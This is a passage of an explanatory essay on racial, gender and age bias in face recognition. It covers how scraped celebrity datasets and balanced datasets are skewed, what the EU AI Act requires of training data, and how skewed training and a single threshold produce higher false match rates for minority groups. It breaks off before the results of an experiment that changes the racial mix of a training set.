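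Later training sets were much larger but came from similar places. In *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Deng (2019) name three commonly used sets, CASIA-WebFace, VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M, and say that their makers typically scraped sites such as Google Images. They calculate that East Asia and India together contribute only 8% of commonly used training sets, although they hold 44% of the world's population.

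MS-Celeb-1M shows how a cut-off by fame can produce such a gap. It contains about ten million photographs of about 100,000 people. Its makers started from a list of a million celebrities in Freebase, a public database, and kept only the top 100,000. Wang and Deng could find only about 5,000 Asian and 2,000 Indian people among them. They later found more in the part of the list that the makers had cut.

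Using photographs of famous people also skews a dataset by age. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) wanted to build a test set from VGGFace2, which has more than 3 million photographs of over 9,000 people. Their count for people aged 50 and over was 77 for Black women and 56 for Asian women, so they excluded older people. In NIST's results, the best algorithm falsely matched older West African women more often than any other group.

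Even the famous people who are included in a dataset don't look in their photographs as they would at a border gate, because, as Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) observe in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, photographs are online because somebody wanted them there.

All these figures describe datasets that academics use. Companies seldom say what they train on, so outsiders can't count how many people from each group are in the training data for most of the products that NIST tests, including the Chinese algorithms that do well on East Asian faces. The Federation of American Scientists expects that companies also use scraped photographs, or photographs that users have uploaded and labelled. Google and Meta have done this with datasets that may exceed 100 million images.

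### A test with the same skew

A skewed training set would do less damage if tests exposed it. But Labeled Faces in the Wild became a standard test, and Wang and Deng point out that a method tuned to the most common faces in training will score well on a test with the same bias. A developer who has to choose between two versions of a program can be misled in this way. In the invented figures below, the test comparisons follow the 77.5% and 22.5% shares of men and women in Labeled Faces in the Wild:

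| | Error rate, men | Error rate, women | Average on that mix | Average on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.84% | 1.25% |
| Version 2 | 0.4% | 2.3% | 0.83% | 1.35% |

A developer who looks only at the average picks version 2, which is worse for women and has the wider gap. If developers make such choices repeatedly over several years, they can bias a whole field toward the majority group without anyone noticing.

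Reporting each group separately removes the problem, and it then hardly matters how many people each group has in the test. Wu and Bowyer checked this by drawing samples of 200, 100 and 50 people from each of eight groups. The spread of similarity scores within each group stayed the same, both for pairs of the same person and for pairs of strangers. (This holds for comparisons of two photographs. In searches, the size of the gallery matters too.)

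### Why equal numbers are not enough

Wang and Deng, who work at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT), built two training sets to meet two of the standards. BUPT-Globalface has 2 million photographs of 38,000 celebrities in roughly the racial proportions of the world's population. BUPT-Balancedface has 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 celebrities, with about 7,000 people in each of four groups they call Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African.

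They sorted the people in MS-Celeb-1M into four groups using the nationality field in Freebase and the Face++ software. *Gender Shades* had found that Face++ mislabeled the gender of a third of darker-skinned women. Because the dataset had too few Asians and Indians, they downloaded more photographs through Google and cleaned them, partly by hand. They also removed anyone who appeared in Racial Faces in the Wild, a test set with the same four groups.

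The balanced set that Gwilliam and colleagues examined had 7,000 people in each group, but 326,484 photographs of Caucasians and only 275,095 of Indians, or about 47 per person against 39. The number of photographs per person matters because a network learns from them how much one face can change. Gwilliam and colleagues found that adding photographs of people already in a dataset sometimes raises accuracy more than adding new people does.

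They also measured how much of each picture the face takes up. African and Caucasian faces filled about as much of the frame as faces did in Racial Faces in the Wild, but many Asian and Indian faces filled more of it. A network trained on these pictures is therefore trained on some groups mostly in close-up, then tested on all groups at the same distance. Wang and Deng downloaded pictures of Asian and Indian faces separately from Google, which seems a likely cause of the difference. The Federation of American Scientists suggests another cause, that photographs from different countries may follow different conventions or come from different cameras. Cropping every face to the same small square first, as ArcFace does, would remove part of the difference.

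Mislabeled photographs are harder to detect. When Wu and Bowyer compared photographs that VGGFace2 labels as the same person, many pairs had similarity scores no higher than those of pairs showing different people, presumably because they did show different people. An automatic clean-up removed 49,468 of about 1.29 million photographs, or nearly 4%. Each wrong label trains the network to treat two different people as one. If such errors are more common in one group, the network learns less accurately from the same number of photographs of that group, and counting photographs won't reveal the problem. MS-Celeb-1M, the main source of the BUPT datasets, also contains mislabeled photographs.

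The photographs also differ in lighting, pose and sharpness. Wu and Bowyer found that the average brightness of images in BUPT-Balancedface and two other balanced datasets ranged from below 10 (nearly black) to above 220 (nearly washed out). Varied poses are useful in a training set as long as every group has them, but in a test set they can distort comparisons between groups.

To see how much, they built their own test set from VGGFace2, keeping only good-quality, well-exposed, fairly frontal photographs and removing those suspected of having the wrong name. They did not equalise the size of the groups, so the set had 3,631 white men and 188 Black women. They compared it with Balanced Faces in the Wild, which also comes from VGGFace2 and has equal numbers of people in eight groups. With the threshold set so that white men had the same false match rate on both sets, the rate for Asian women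 was about 53 times the white men's rate on the balanced set and 16 times on the new one. For Black women, the ratio fell only from about 36 to 30.

Much of the gap that the balanced test found for Asian women may therefore have come from the photographs, but little of the gap for Black women did. The new set also leaves out people aged 50 and over, which could account for some of the change, but both ratios are still large.

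Researchers still use these datasets. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) trains its main models on BUPT-Balancedface and tests them on Racial Faces in the Wild and Balanced Faces in the Wild, arguing that equal numbers of people and images across groups reduce confounding. Balancing does reduce confounding from unequal numbers, but experiments have often found that training on balanced data doesn't produce equal error rates.

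### Which groups to count

Balancing a dataset requires deciding what the groups are and who belongs to them. The Federation of American Scientists asks whether Chinese and Japanese people should count as one group or two, and how to classify people of mixed descent. It concludes that, because race is a social construct without agreed boundaries, a completely unbiased dataset is an ill-defined goal. Gwilliam and colleagues note that every image in BUPT-Balancedface is assigned to one of four categories, which sometimes contradicts the person's own account of their race. Nationality is also a weak guide, since a British singer of Indian descent would be put in the wrong group unless the software or a human checker caught the error.

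Names for groups also vary between studies. Kotwal and Marcel warn that "Asian" often means East Asian in this literature, with South Asians listed as "Indian". In the National Physical Laboratory's tests of British police software, "Asian" mostly meant South Asian, so comparing Asian error rates between the two kinds of study means comparing different groups of people.

Skin tone looks like a way out, because it is visible and comes in degrees. Kotwal and Marcel describe three scales, including the Fitzpatrick scale from *Gender Shades*:

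| Scale | Steps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 6 | the skin's reaction to ultraviolet light |
| von Luschan | 36 | comparison with standard coloured tiles |
| Monk | 10 | a range of tones meant to be broader and more inclusive |

*Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition* (2022), by the team that built the BUPT datasets, sorts the photographs in them into four or eight bands of skin tone instead of four races. But a photograph records skin and lighting together, so a grader who doesn't know how bright the light was can easily misjudge the tone. Skin tone also doesn't capture the shape of the face. If the software confuses strangers because of the structure of their eyes or cheeks, a dataset with a perfect spread of tones could still have too few of the faces needed to train it.

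Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balacing Beyond Discrete Categories*, keep the four groups but treat membership as a matter of degree. A classifier gives every photograph four scores, one for each group. The score of person *j* for the group *y* on their label is the average over that person's *M* photographs, and the score of the group is the average over its *N* people:

- person's score: S(*j*, *y*) = (1/*M*) × the sum of the scores for *y* over the photographs of *j*
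- group's score: G(*y*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of S(*j*, *y*) over the people labelled *y*

Two groups of 7,000 people can have quite different group scores, so Neto and colleagues argue that equal numbers don't make a dataset balanced. In the simplest version of their method, they repeatedly find the group with the lowest score and remove the person in it who fits the label least well. They removed between 3.5% and 50% of the people this way, and report that networks trained on the remaining data were fairer than networks trained after removing the same number of people at random.

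The score depends on categories that people chose, because it measures the confidence of a classifier trained on them. The method also starts by discarding the faces that fit their category worst. Some of these are mislabelled, but others belong to people who could be in more than one group. Balancing a dataset by this measure can therefore reduce its coverage of people with mixed ancestry, who were probably already rare in it.

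### Asking people instead of guessing

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people agreed to this use and stated their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so Sony AI did not have to guess them. They can withdraw their pictures without losing their pay, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Of the 27 earlier collections that Xiang and colleagues compared with FHIBE, most were scraped, only four mention consent, and their makers have withdrawn seven.

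FHIBE is not statistically representative of the world, nor is it balanced by region. Africa supplies 44.7% of the images, Asia and Oceania 40.6%, North America 6.0% and Europe 4.4%. This is defensible because FHIBE was designed for testing, as *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) explains, and because it covers people whom other test sets mostly lack. One earlier consent-based collection, for example, came entirely from North America. Even so, when FHIBE is divided by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone, the resulting 1,234 groups have a median of only nine images each.

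The dataset's detailed labels let Xiang and colleagues look for reasons behind the gaps. Three face verification networks, including ArcFace and FaceNet, were less accurate for people who use "she" than for others, and the researchers traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They argue that a developer in this case would do better to make the network robust to changes of hair than to collect more women's faces. They also found much larger gaps across eight tasks between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by either alone, which counts against using skin tone as a stand-in for race.

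Which group fares worse can depend on the test set. Software that finds people in pictures did better on darker skin in FHIBE and better on lighter skin in FACET, another fairness dataset. For one of the programs, the gap in FHIBE disappeared when Xiang and colleagues looked only at pictures showing most of the body.

Such collections are unlikely to replace scraped ones for training soon because they are expensive. Sony AI paid about $10.75 for each photograph in FHIBE, and spent roughly another $450,000 on checks, legal work and the data platform. At that price, a dataset the size of MS-Celeb-1M, which has ten million photographs, would cost more than $100 million. Photographs people submit of themselves are also less varied, with the subject usually close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and for many tasks the software scored better on them than on scraped pictures. A good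 result on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a system would work on surveillance footage.

### "Sufficiently representative" in European law

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the data suppliers use to train and test high-risk systems be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is intended to be used on, and must take account of where it will operate. Under this rule, a Japanese training set that is suitable for a system used in Osaka could be unsuitable for one used in Lisbon.

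The article gives no percentages or minimum numbers and does not require equal shares. People could argue over which of the other two standards "sufficiently" means. The supplier of the airport system could say that 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B match the proportions among travellers, and a regulator could answer that 1,000 people are too few for the system to learn from. Suppliers may also combine several datasets to meet the requirement.

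The duty applies to face recognition from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the July 2026 amendments. It covers only high-risk uses. The list of these uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, and software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics. The list excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they say they are, so the duty doesn't apply to phone locks and many passport gates.

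A supplier that has no record of anyone's ethnicity can't count how many people in its dataset belong to each ethnic group, and European privacy law restricts the collection of such records. The July amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, therefore add Article 4a, which lets suppliers process sensitive data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Suppliers must delete the sensitive data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so a later auditor may be unable to repeat the count.

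## How a skewed training set makes the majority the default

A network trained mostly on one group tends to fit that group best, even if nobody intends it, because training reduces the average error and most of the examples in that average come from the majority. The training set also contains too few minority faces for the network to learn how they differ, so it can represent strangers from a minority group as more alike than they are. A system that applies the same similarity threshold to everyone can then falsely match them. Much of the mathematics behind this explanation comes from simplified models and from tasks other than face recognition. It shows how a skewed training set could cause the gaps in NIST's results, but only experiments can measure how much it contributes to them.

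### An average that the majority dominates

Training adjusts the network to lower a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training photographs. The loss is an average over all the photographs, so each group counts in proportion to its share. If group *g* has share w_g and average loss L_g, the total is

L = Σ (w_g × L_g)

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, split the loss for a whole population in the same way. For a training set with 95% of its photographs from the majority and 5% from a minority, the formula becomes

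L = 0.95 × L(majority) + 0.05 × L(minority)

For simplicity, let the loss be the average error rate on a training set that is 95% majority and 5% minority. Suppose a change to the network cuts the majority's error by 1 percentage point and raises the minority's by 10. The average changes by 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 10 = −0.45 points, so training favours the change. At this split, a 1-point reduction in the majority's error outweighs any increase of less than 19 points in the minority's. If the groups were equal in size, the same change would raise the average by 4.5 points, and training would work against it.

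Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, note that speech recognisers tend to do worse for non-native speakers because they contribute less to the average error that training minimises. They also show that the gap can grow over time. If poor accuracy drives minority users away and the supplier retrains on those who remain, the minority's share falls further, and even a system that started out fair can become unfair. This could happen to a photo service that learns from its users' pictures, but not to a system trained on a fixed collection of celebrity photographs.

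This can happen without group labels. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) illustrates this by fitting one straight line to two groups. Noise in the measurements flattens the line, pulling its predictions towards the overall average, so they are worst for people far from that average. In a 95/5 mix, the overall average is 19 times as far from the minority's average as from the majority's.

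In face recognition, the skew in training can be larger than the skew in the dataset, because the network learns by comparing faces. If a developer draws pairs of strangers at random from the 95/5 set, 90.25% of the pairs (0.95²) show two majority people and 0.25% (0.05²) show two minority people. The network therefore trains on 361 times as many comparisons between majority people as between minority people. Searching for strangers who look alike, as Google's researchers did for FaceNet, should offset part of this imbalance, since look-alikes usually come from the same group.

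The weighting of the average matters only if no single setting of the network minimises the loss for both groups. If one did, training could reach it whatever each group's share of the data. Networks with tens of millions of adjustable numbers can fit most of their training examples, so the minority's low weight in the average can't be the whole explanation for its higher error rate. The network also has fewer examples from the minority to generalise from.

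### Fewer examples to learn from

A developer could count every minority photograph 19 times and so give both groups equal weight, but the network would still have seen few minority people. Rolf and colleagues model how a group's loss on new examples depends on the amount of data:

R_g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

- n_g is the number of training examples from group *g*, and n is the number from all groups together.
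- σ_g and τ_g set how much the group's own examples and the whole dataset matter.
- p and q set how quickly the loss falls as the data grow.
- δ_g is a floor that more data of the same kind cannot lower.

In face recognition, the term with n might cover skills a model can learn from any face, such as allowing for a turned head or a dim room. The term with n_g would cover what is particular to the group, such as which details vary from one member to the next.

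In a dataset of 95,000 majority people and 5,000 minority people, with p and q both 0.5 and σ the same for both groups, the own-group term is about 4.4 times as large for the minority (the square root of 19). Adding 5,000 minority people would cut the minority's own-group term by 29% and its whole-dataset term by 2.4%. Adding 5,000 majority people instead would cut the minority's whole-dataset term by the same 2.4% but leave its own-group term unchanged.

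Under this model, copying the population's proportions is a poor choice even for a developer who cares only about average accuracy. If the dataset's total size is fixed, the best share for group *g* is proportional to (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. At an airport where 5% of travellers belong to the minority, with the same values as before, the best training set would be about 12% minority. The group has so few examples that each new one improves its accuracy a lot, which more than makes up for the group's small weight in the average.

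The model is a rough guide. When Rolf and colleagues fitted it to photographs of animals and vehicles, p came out close to 0.5, and pictures from the other group hardly helped. With book reviews, the size of the whole dataset mattered more. The fits were also unstable, with ten small pilot samples of reviews giving recommended shares for one genre that ranged from 0.002% to 82% of a larger dataset. The formula also assumes that extra data from other groups never does harm, but in one of their experiments, removing 7,401 of 16,965 skin images from a training set improved the detection of cancer in the remaining kinds of image from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is a perfect ranking. None of their five datasets involved face recognition.

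A shortage of examples is only one reason for a group to have a high error rate. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error for each group into three parts:

error of group *g* = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain under the best possible rule, because the input lacks enough information. Bias, in the statistical rather than the demographic sense, is the extra error from a method that misses the best rule even when averaged over many possible training sets. Variance is the error that depends on which training set was drawn. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, Chen and colleagues attach weights to the noise and variance, some of them negative because random variation sometimes corrects a wrong answer.

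The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, and each part needs its own remedy:

| Source of the gap | Example with faces | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | few minority people in the training set | more people from that group |
| Bias | a network too simple to fit both groups | a more flexible network |
| Noise | photographs too dark to show the features | better photographs, or more information about each person |

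If noise differs between groups, developers can equalise the groups' errors only by using more information or by accepting worse predictions than they could otherwise make. A developer can check whether more data would help by plotting a group's error against its number of examples. Chen and colleagues found that curves that fall quickly at first and then level off fitted their data well. They tested predictions of income, hospital deaths and book ratings. They acknowledge that it is often hard to estimate the level at which a curve would flatten.

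Sometimes a group's share of the training data makes no difference. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, gave already trained models a second round of training on 11 datasets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100%. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the second round included any. A model for detecting skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the second round included none from that source. A larger share did not reliably help groups that were rare in the first round or on which the model initially did badly.

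Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters only if the model already represents the groups differently. Their proof covers the case where two groups have nearly the same representations for examples with the same label and the developer retrains only the network's last layer. Changing the shares then cannot help one group much more than the other. The result may not carry over directly to face recognition, which has to separate any number of strangers, because their tasks had only two possible answers. It still suggests that how a network represents minority faces matters as much as how many of them it was trained on.

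### Features chosen to separate the majority

In a modern network it is hard to see which features training has kept. An older method does the same job in the open. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, treated a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels as a list of 65,536 brightness values and shortened the list as follows:

1. Average the M training photographs, pixel by pixel, to get a mean face Ψ.
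2. Subtract Ψ from each photograph, which leaves its difference dₙ from the mean.
3. Find the direction u₁ in which the training faces differ most, meaning the u of length one that maximises (1/M) × Σ (u · dₙ)². Then find u₂, at right angles to u₁, which captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.
4. Keep the top few directions and discard the rest. A new face x becomes a short list of weights, ωₖ = uₖ · (x − Ψ), and two faces are alike if their weights are close.

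Each direction is a ghostly picture of a face, called an "eigenface" after the mathematical term eigenvector. In many of their tests, Turk and Pentland kept seven eigenfaces from 16 training photographs. They built on a study by Sirovich and Kirby, who had found that about 40 such pictures could reproduce 115 photographs with an error of about 2%. All 115 photographs showed Caucasian men, so the 40 pictures captured how those men differed from each other and were unlikely to capture features that vary mainly among other people.

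A small invented example shows how the choice depends on the shares. Suppose that faces vary in only two directions and that the system has room for one. The two groups have the same average face and the same total amount of variation, but they vary in different ways:

| | Variance in the majority | Variance in the minority | Variance in the 95/5 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
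| Direction 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

The method keeps direction 1, so majority faces retain 83% of their variation (1.0 out of 1.2) and minority faces retain 17%. Minority people differ from each other as much as majority people do, but the system has discarded most of those differences. If the two groups' shares of the training set were swapped, the current majority's faces would look alike to the system instead. If the method could keep both directions, neither group would lose any variation.

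The mean face looks like a stored picture of a "normal" person and mostly reflects the majority, but it has no effect on comparisons. It drops out when the system subtracts one person's weights from another's, because (x − Ψ) − (y − Ψ) = x − y. The harm in comparisons comes from the choice of directions. The mean does matter for detection, since Turk and Pentland's system rejected a picture as not a face if the mean and the eigenfaces together could not reproduce it closely. The system might therefore reject a face unlike any in the training set.

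In *Simulating the "other-race effect" as a problem in perceptual learning* (1991), O'Toole, Deffenbacher and colleagues trained a simple network to reproduce photographs of real faces, most of one race and a few of another. The network reproduced new majority faces better than new minority faces, and its versions of the minority faces resembled each other more. The result held with Caucasian faces as the majority and Japanese faces as the minority, and vice versa. This is strong evidence that each group's share of the training photographs caused the effect, at least in that network, because a group whose faces were inherently harder to tell apart would have done worse both times.

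A group's share of the training data does not explain every such gap, however. *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (2019) applies the eigenface method to Labeled Faces in the Wild, the mostly male news collection. The method reproduces women's faces less accurately than men's, as the skew would suggest, but the gap remains when men and women are equally likely to be sampled. In *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018), Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues found similar gaps in several datasets and noted that they can occur even when the groups are similar in size. One possible reason is that pictures of one group vary in more ways, in hairstyle for example, so the same few directions capture less of the variation.

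### How embeddings crowd together

Deep networks learn whatever features help separate the people in the training set, rather than the directions of greatest variation, but the result can be the same. If only one of 10,000 people in the training set belongs to a certain minority, the network can identify that person by features the whole minority shares, and nothing in training pushes it to learn finer ones. When the finished system later processes the faces of two different people from that minority who were not in the training set, it may place both near the same point. With 500 minority people in the training set, shared features would not be enough, and the network would have to learn what distinguishes them.

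This crowding raises similarity scores. Suppose that the embedding of each minority face is

x = √c × g + √(1 − c) × e

where g is a direction that the whole group shares, e is the person's own direction, and the two have length one and lie at right angles. If the own directions of two strangers are at right angles on average, the cosine between their embeddings averages c. With c = 0 the average score is 0, and with c = 0.1 it is 0.1.

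Scores for two photographs of the same person also rise, but by less. If the person's own directions in the two photographs have a cosine of 0.70, the full score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.73. Scores for strangers have risen by 0.10 and same-person scores by only 0.03, so the two kinds of pair are harder to tell apart. Both increases fit NIST's mugshot results for Black people.

### Minority collapse

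Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied an extreme form of crowding, which they call minority collapse, in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They considered a network that sorts pictures into classes, some with many training pictures and some with few. The network's last layer holds one direction for each class, as ArcFace's does for each person during training.

A full network is too complicated to analyse, so researchers keep only the last layer. They assume that the rest of the network can place each picture's features anywhere, as long as the average squared length of the features stays under a limit. A similar limit applies to the class directions. These limits stand in for weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights.

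When all K classes have the same number of pictures, the best solution spreads the class directions out evenly, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. As the ratio of pictures in a large class to pictures in a small one grows, the directions of the small classes move closer together. Above some ratio they coincide, and the network then gives all the small classes the same probability as each other, whatever the picture shows. This happens because the large classes dominate the average loss, so the best solution uses the limited lengths and angles to separate those classes from each other.

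The proof covers only the limit in which R goes to infinity, with a fixed number of classes and at least as many features as classes. Fang and colleagues found the collapse at finite R by solving the simplified model on a computer. They then trained real networks on two standard ten-class collections, one of clothing and one of animals and vehicles, and saw the same collapse. In one type of network, when seven of the ten classes were large, the collapse appeared only when R reached 3,000 on the clothing and 5,000 on the animals and vehicles.

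In another test they kept the small classes at five or six pictures each and made the large classes 1,000 times as big. Accuracy on the small classes fell, although the network had as many pictures of them as before. This contradicts the scaling model's assumption that other groups' data can only help. A developer who adds millions of majority photographs could therefore make a system worse for a minority.

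Copying the small classes' pictures helped somewhat. In one test on clothing with R = 1,000, it raised accuracy on the small classes from 20% to 57%, but in another only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Copying each of these pictures 1,000 times gave the classes equal weight but never gave the best accuracy on new pictures. This may be because the small classes also lack variety, which copies don't add.

Minority collapse doesn't prove that face recognition merges minority races. Each class in face recognition is one person, so the theorem is about people with few photographs, whereas a demographic skew usually means few people from a group. In BUPT-Balancedface, for instance, Caucasians had only about 1.2 times as many photographs each as Indians. The theorem's condition also fails for ArcFace, which has 512 features, far fewer than the 85,000 people in one of its training sets. And the theorem's model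 lets features take any value, regardless of what the pictures look like, so a white actor with three photographs would collapse together with a Korean singer with three.

The milder effect is more relevant to faces. Even when the imbalance was too small to cause collapse, Fang and colleagues found smaller angles between small classes than between large ones, both in the model and in real networks. Something similar could happen to minority people if they are less famous and so have fewer photographs each.

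### One threshold for everyone

Crowded embeddings cause false matches only when a threshold turns scores into decisions. Suppose that the scores of different-person pairs within a group follow a bell curve with mean μ_g and standard deviation s_g. At threshold T, the group's false match rate is

FMR_g(T) = 1 − Φ((T − μ_g) / s_g)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let the standard deviation be 0.1 for both groups, the threshold 0.4 and the majority's mean 0. The minority's mean of 0.1 in the crowding example is then a shift of one standard deviation, which multiplies false matches by 43, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Smaller and larger shifts give the following rates:

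| Mean score of strangers | False match rate at 0.4 | Multiple of the majority's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 (majority) | 1 in 31,600 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 4,300 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 740 | 43 |
| 0.15 | 1 in 160 | 196 |
| 0.20 | 1 in 44 | 718 |

On this scale, a shift of about 0.08 would be enough to produce a 23-fold gap, the average the Federation of American Scientists found between West Africans and Eastern Europeans. NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible cause of such shifts.

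A minority group's false match rate can rise even if its mean score stays the same, because, as Kotwal and Marcel point out, groups can also differ in the shape of their score distributions. If the minority's mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 0.14, the false match rate would be about 1 in 470. The standard deviation could rise like this if the network used fewer independent features to describe the minority's faces.

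An operator who checks only the overall false match rate is unlikely to notice the minority's much higher rate of 1 in 740. If test pairs are drawn at random from a population that is 95% majority and 5% minority, only 0.25% of them show two minority people. Assuming mixed pairs have the same false match rate as majority pairs, the overall rate is about 1 in 28,600, close to the majority's 1 in 31,600.

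Raising the threshold to 0.5 would lower the minority's false match rate to 1 in 31,600, but it would also cause more missed matches. If same-person scores in the majority have a mean of 0.70 and the same standard deviation of 0.1, the majority's rate of missed matches would rise from 0.13% to 2.3%. The majority's false match rate would fall to about 1 in 3.5 million, but few operators need a rate that low. An operator whose customers are mostly from the majority therefore has a practical reason to leave the threshold at 0.4.

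### What "default" means here

A system has a majority default in its features if its scores separate same-person pairs from strangers better for the majority than for a minority, on photographs of equal quality. It has a majority default in its threshold if the cut-off gives the intended error rate for the majority, or for an average that the majority dominates, and the operator applies that cut-off to everyone. (A system that guesses about people from ambiguous pictures can have a default of another kind, which belongs with statistical stereotyping.)

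Setting a separate threshold for the minority would correct only part of the problem. Suppose the operator in the example could use a threshold of 0.5 for the minority and keep 0.4 for the majority. Both groups would then have a false match rate of 1 in 31,600. But the minority's same-person scores average 0.73, so its rate of missed matches would be about 1.1%, eight times the majority's 0.13%. This gap remains because the features still distinguish minority faces less well. If all the minority's scores had risen by the same 0.10, including those of same-person pairs, the separate threshold would have closed the whole gap.

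A skewed training set, a loss that averages over it, features that separate the people in it and a single cut-off are enough to produce both defaults. The system need not contain a picture of a normal face, a record of anyone's race or a rule that treats one group worse. The majority is whichever group is largest in the dataset, so in a system trained on faces collected in Osaka, the default would be Japanese.

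### What the account predicts

If a skewed training set causes much of the gap in false matches, several things should follow:

- Swapping the groups' shares should reverse the gap, or at least shrink it. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2009), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, found that the advantage for Caucasian faces was far larger in a Western algorithm than in an East Asian one, which fits, although the two may have differed in more than their training data.
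- Adding minority people should reduce false matches in that group more than adding the same number of majority people, and each further batch should help less.
- New minority people should reduce that group's false matches more than new photographs of the people already in the set, because only new people force the network to learn new distinctions. The finding by Gwilliam and colleagues that extra photographs sometimes raise accuracy more is awkward for this prediction, although they did not single out false matches.
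- Strangers from the minority should have higher scores, or more widely spread ones, before anyone sets a threshold, even on excellent photographs.
- If the groups compete for room in the network, a larger network should narrow the gap. If the network has simply seen too few minority people, a larger one should help little.

Researchers can test whether a skewed training set causes the gap in error rates between groups by training the same network repeatedly and changing only the mix of faces. The clearest evidence against this explanation would be a gap that stayed the same size and favored the same group whichever group was in the majority. If the gap shrank but remained when the groups were equal in number, that would suggest the training set was one of several causes. Differences in the photographs, or in how much the faces themselves vary, might explain the rest.

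## Experiments that change the training data

People who blame the training data for unequal errors usually argue in four steps:

1. Training sets contain too few people from some groups.
2. A shortage of people from a group raises the software's errors on that group.
3. The unequal errors of the systems in use have this cause.
4. Balancing the training data would therefore remove them.

The first step is correct for the datasets that outsiders can inspect. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, used software to estimate the gender of the people in a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and found 59,563 men and 22,499 women. Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, report that Color FERET, an older research collection, has a tenth as many African men as white men. The other steps are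 causal claims, so testing them requires comparing systems trained on different data.

### Developers in different regions

Companies in different countries probably train on different faces. Phillips and colleagues took algorithms entered in a 2006 US government test and combined several from Western developers into one algorithm and several from East Asian developers into another. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the Western algorithm did better on Caucasian faces and the East Asian one did better on East Asian faces. When all thresholds were considered together, both did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western algorithm. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the training data are the likely explanation.

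NIST's 2019 study found a similar pattern in newer software, where several Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on East Asian faces. Every algorithm processed the same photographs, so bad pictures of East Asians, or faces that are inherently hard to tell apart, can't fully explain why other algorithms did so much worse on these faces. How the developers built the software must also matter.

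The developers differed in their training photographs, network designs, training methods and the faces they used for their own tests. The photographs are the obvious explanation, but the other differences could matter too. A company in Shanghai presumably tests each new version on Chinese faces and drops the versions that mix them up. That would lower its error rate on East Asians even if its training set were the same as a Western rival's. Neither study had access to the developers' training sets.

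### Updates after *Gender Shades*

Another kind of comparison follows one company's product over time. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini describe how they repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018, on the same portraits of members of parliament. All three companies had updated their gender-labelling software by then, and the error rates for darker women had fallen sharply:

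| Product | *Gender Shades* | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified the gender of 31.4% of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, so industry-wide progress alone does not explain the improvement.

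The Federation of American Scientists says that Microsoft achieved its improvement by balancing its datasets. In its own announcement, Microsoft mentioned both new training data and an improved classifier, so the effect of the data alone is unclear. By August 2018 the companies also knew how the test worked and could have tuned their products to do well on it. The updates show that a company can cut such errors quickly when it tries, at least for gender labels, but not that the same remedy works for false matches.

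### Changing the racial mix

Academic researchers can do what outsiders can't do with a commercial product, which is to train the same network several times and change only the people in the training set. Wang and Deng drew training sets of 12,000 celebrities from BUPT-Globalface, kept the three smaller groups equal in size, and raised the share of Caucasians from 40% to 70%. They tested each network on pairs of photographs from Racial Faces in the Wild, where random guessing gets half the pairs wrong. The error rates at the two extremes were:

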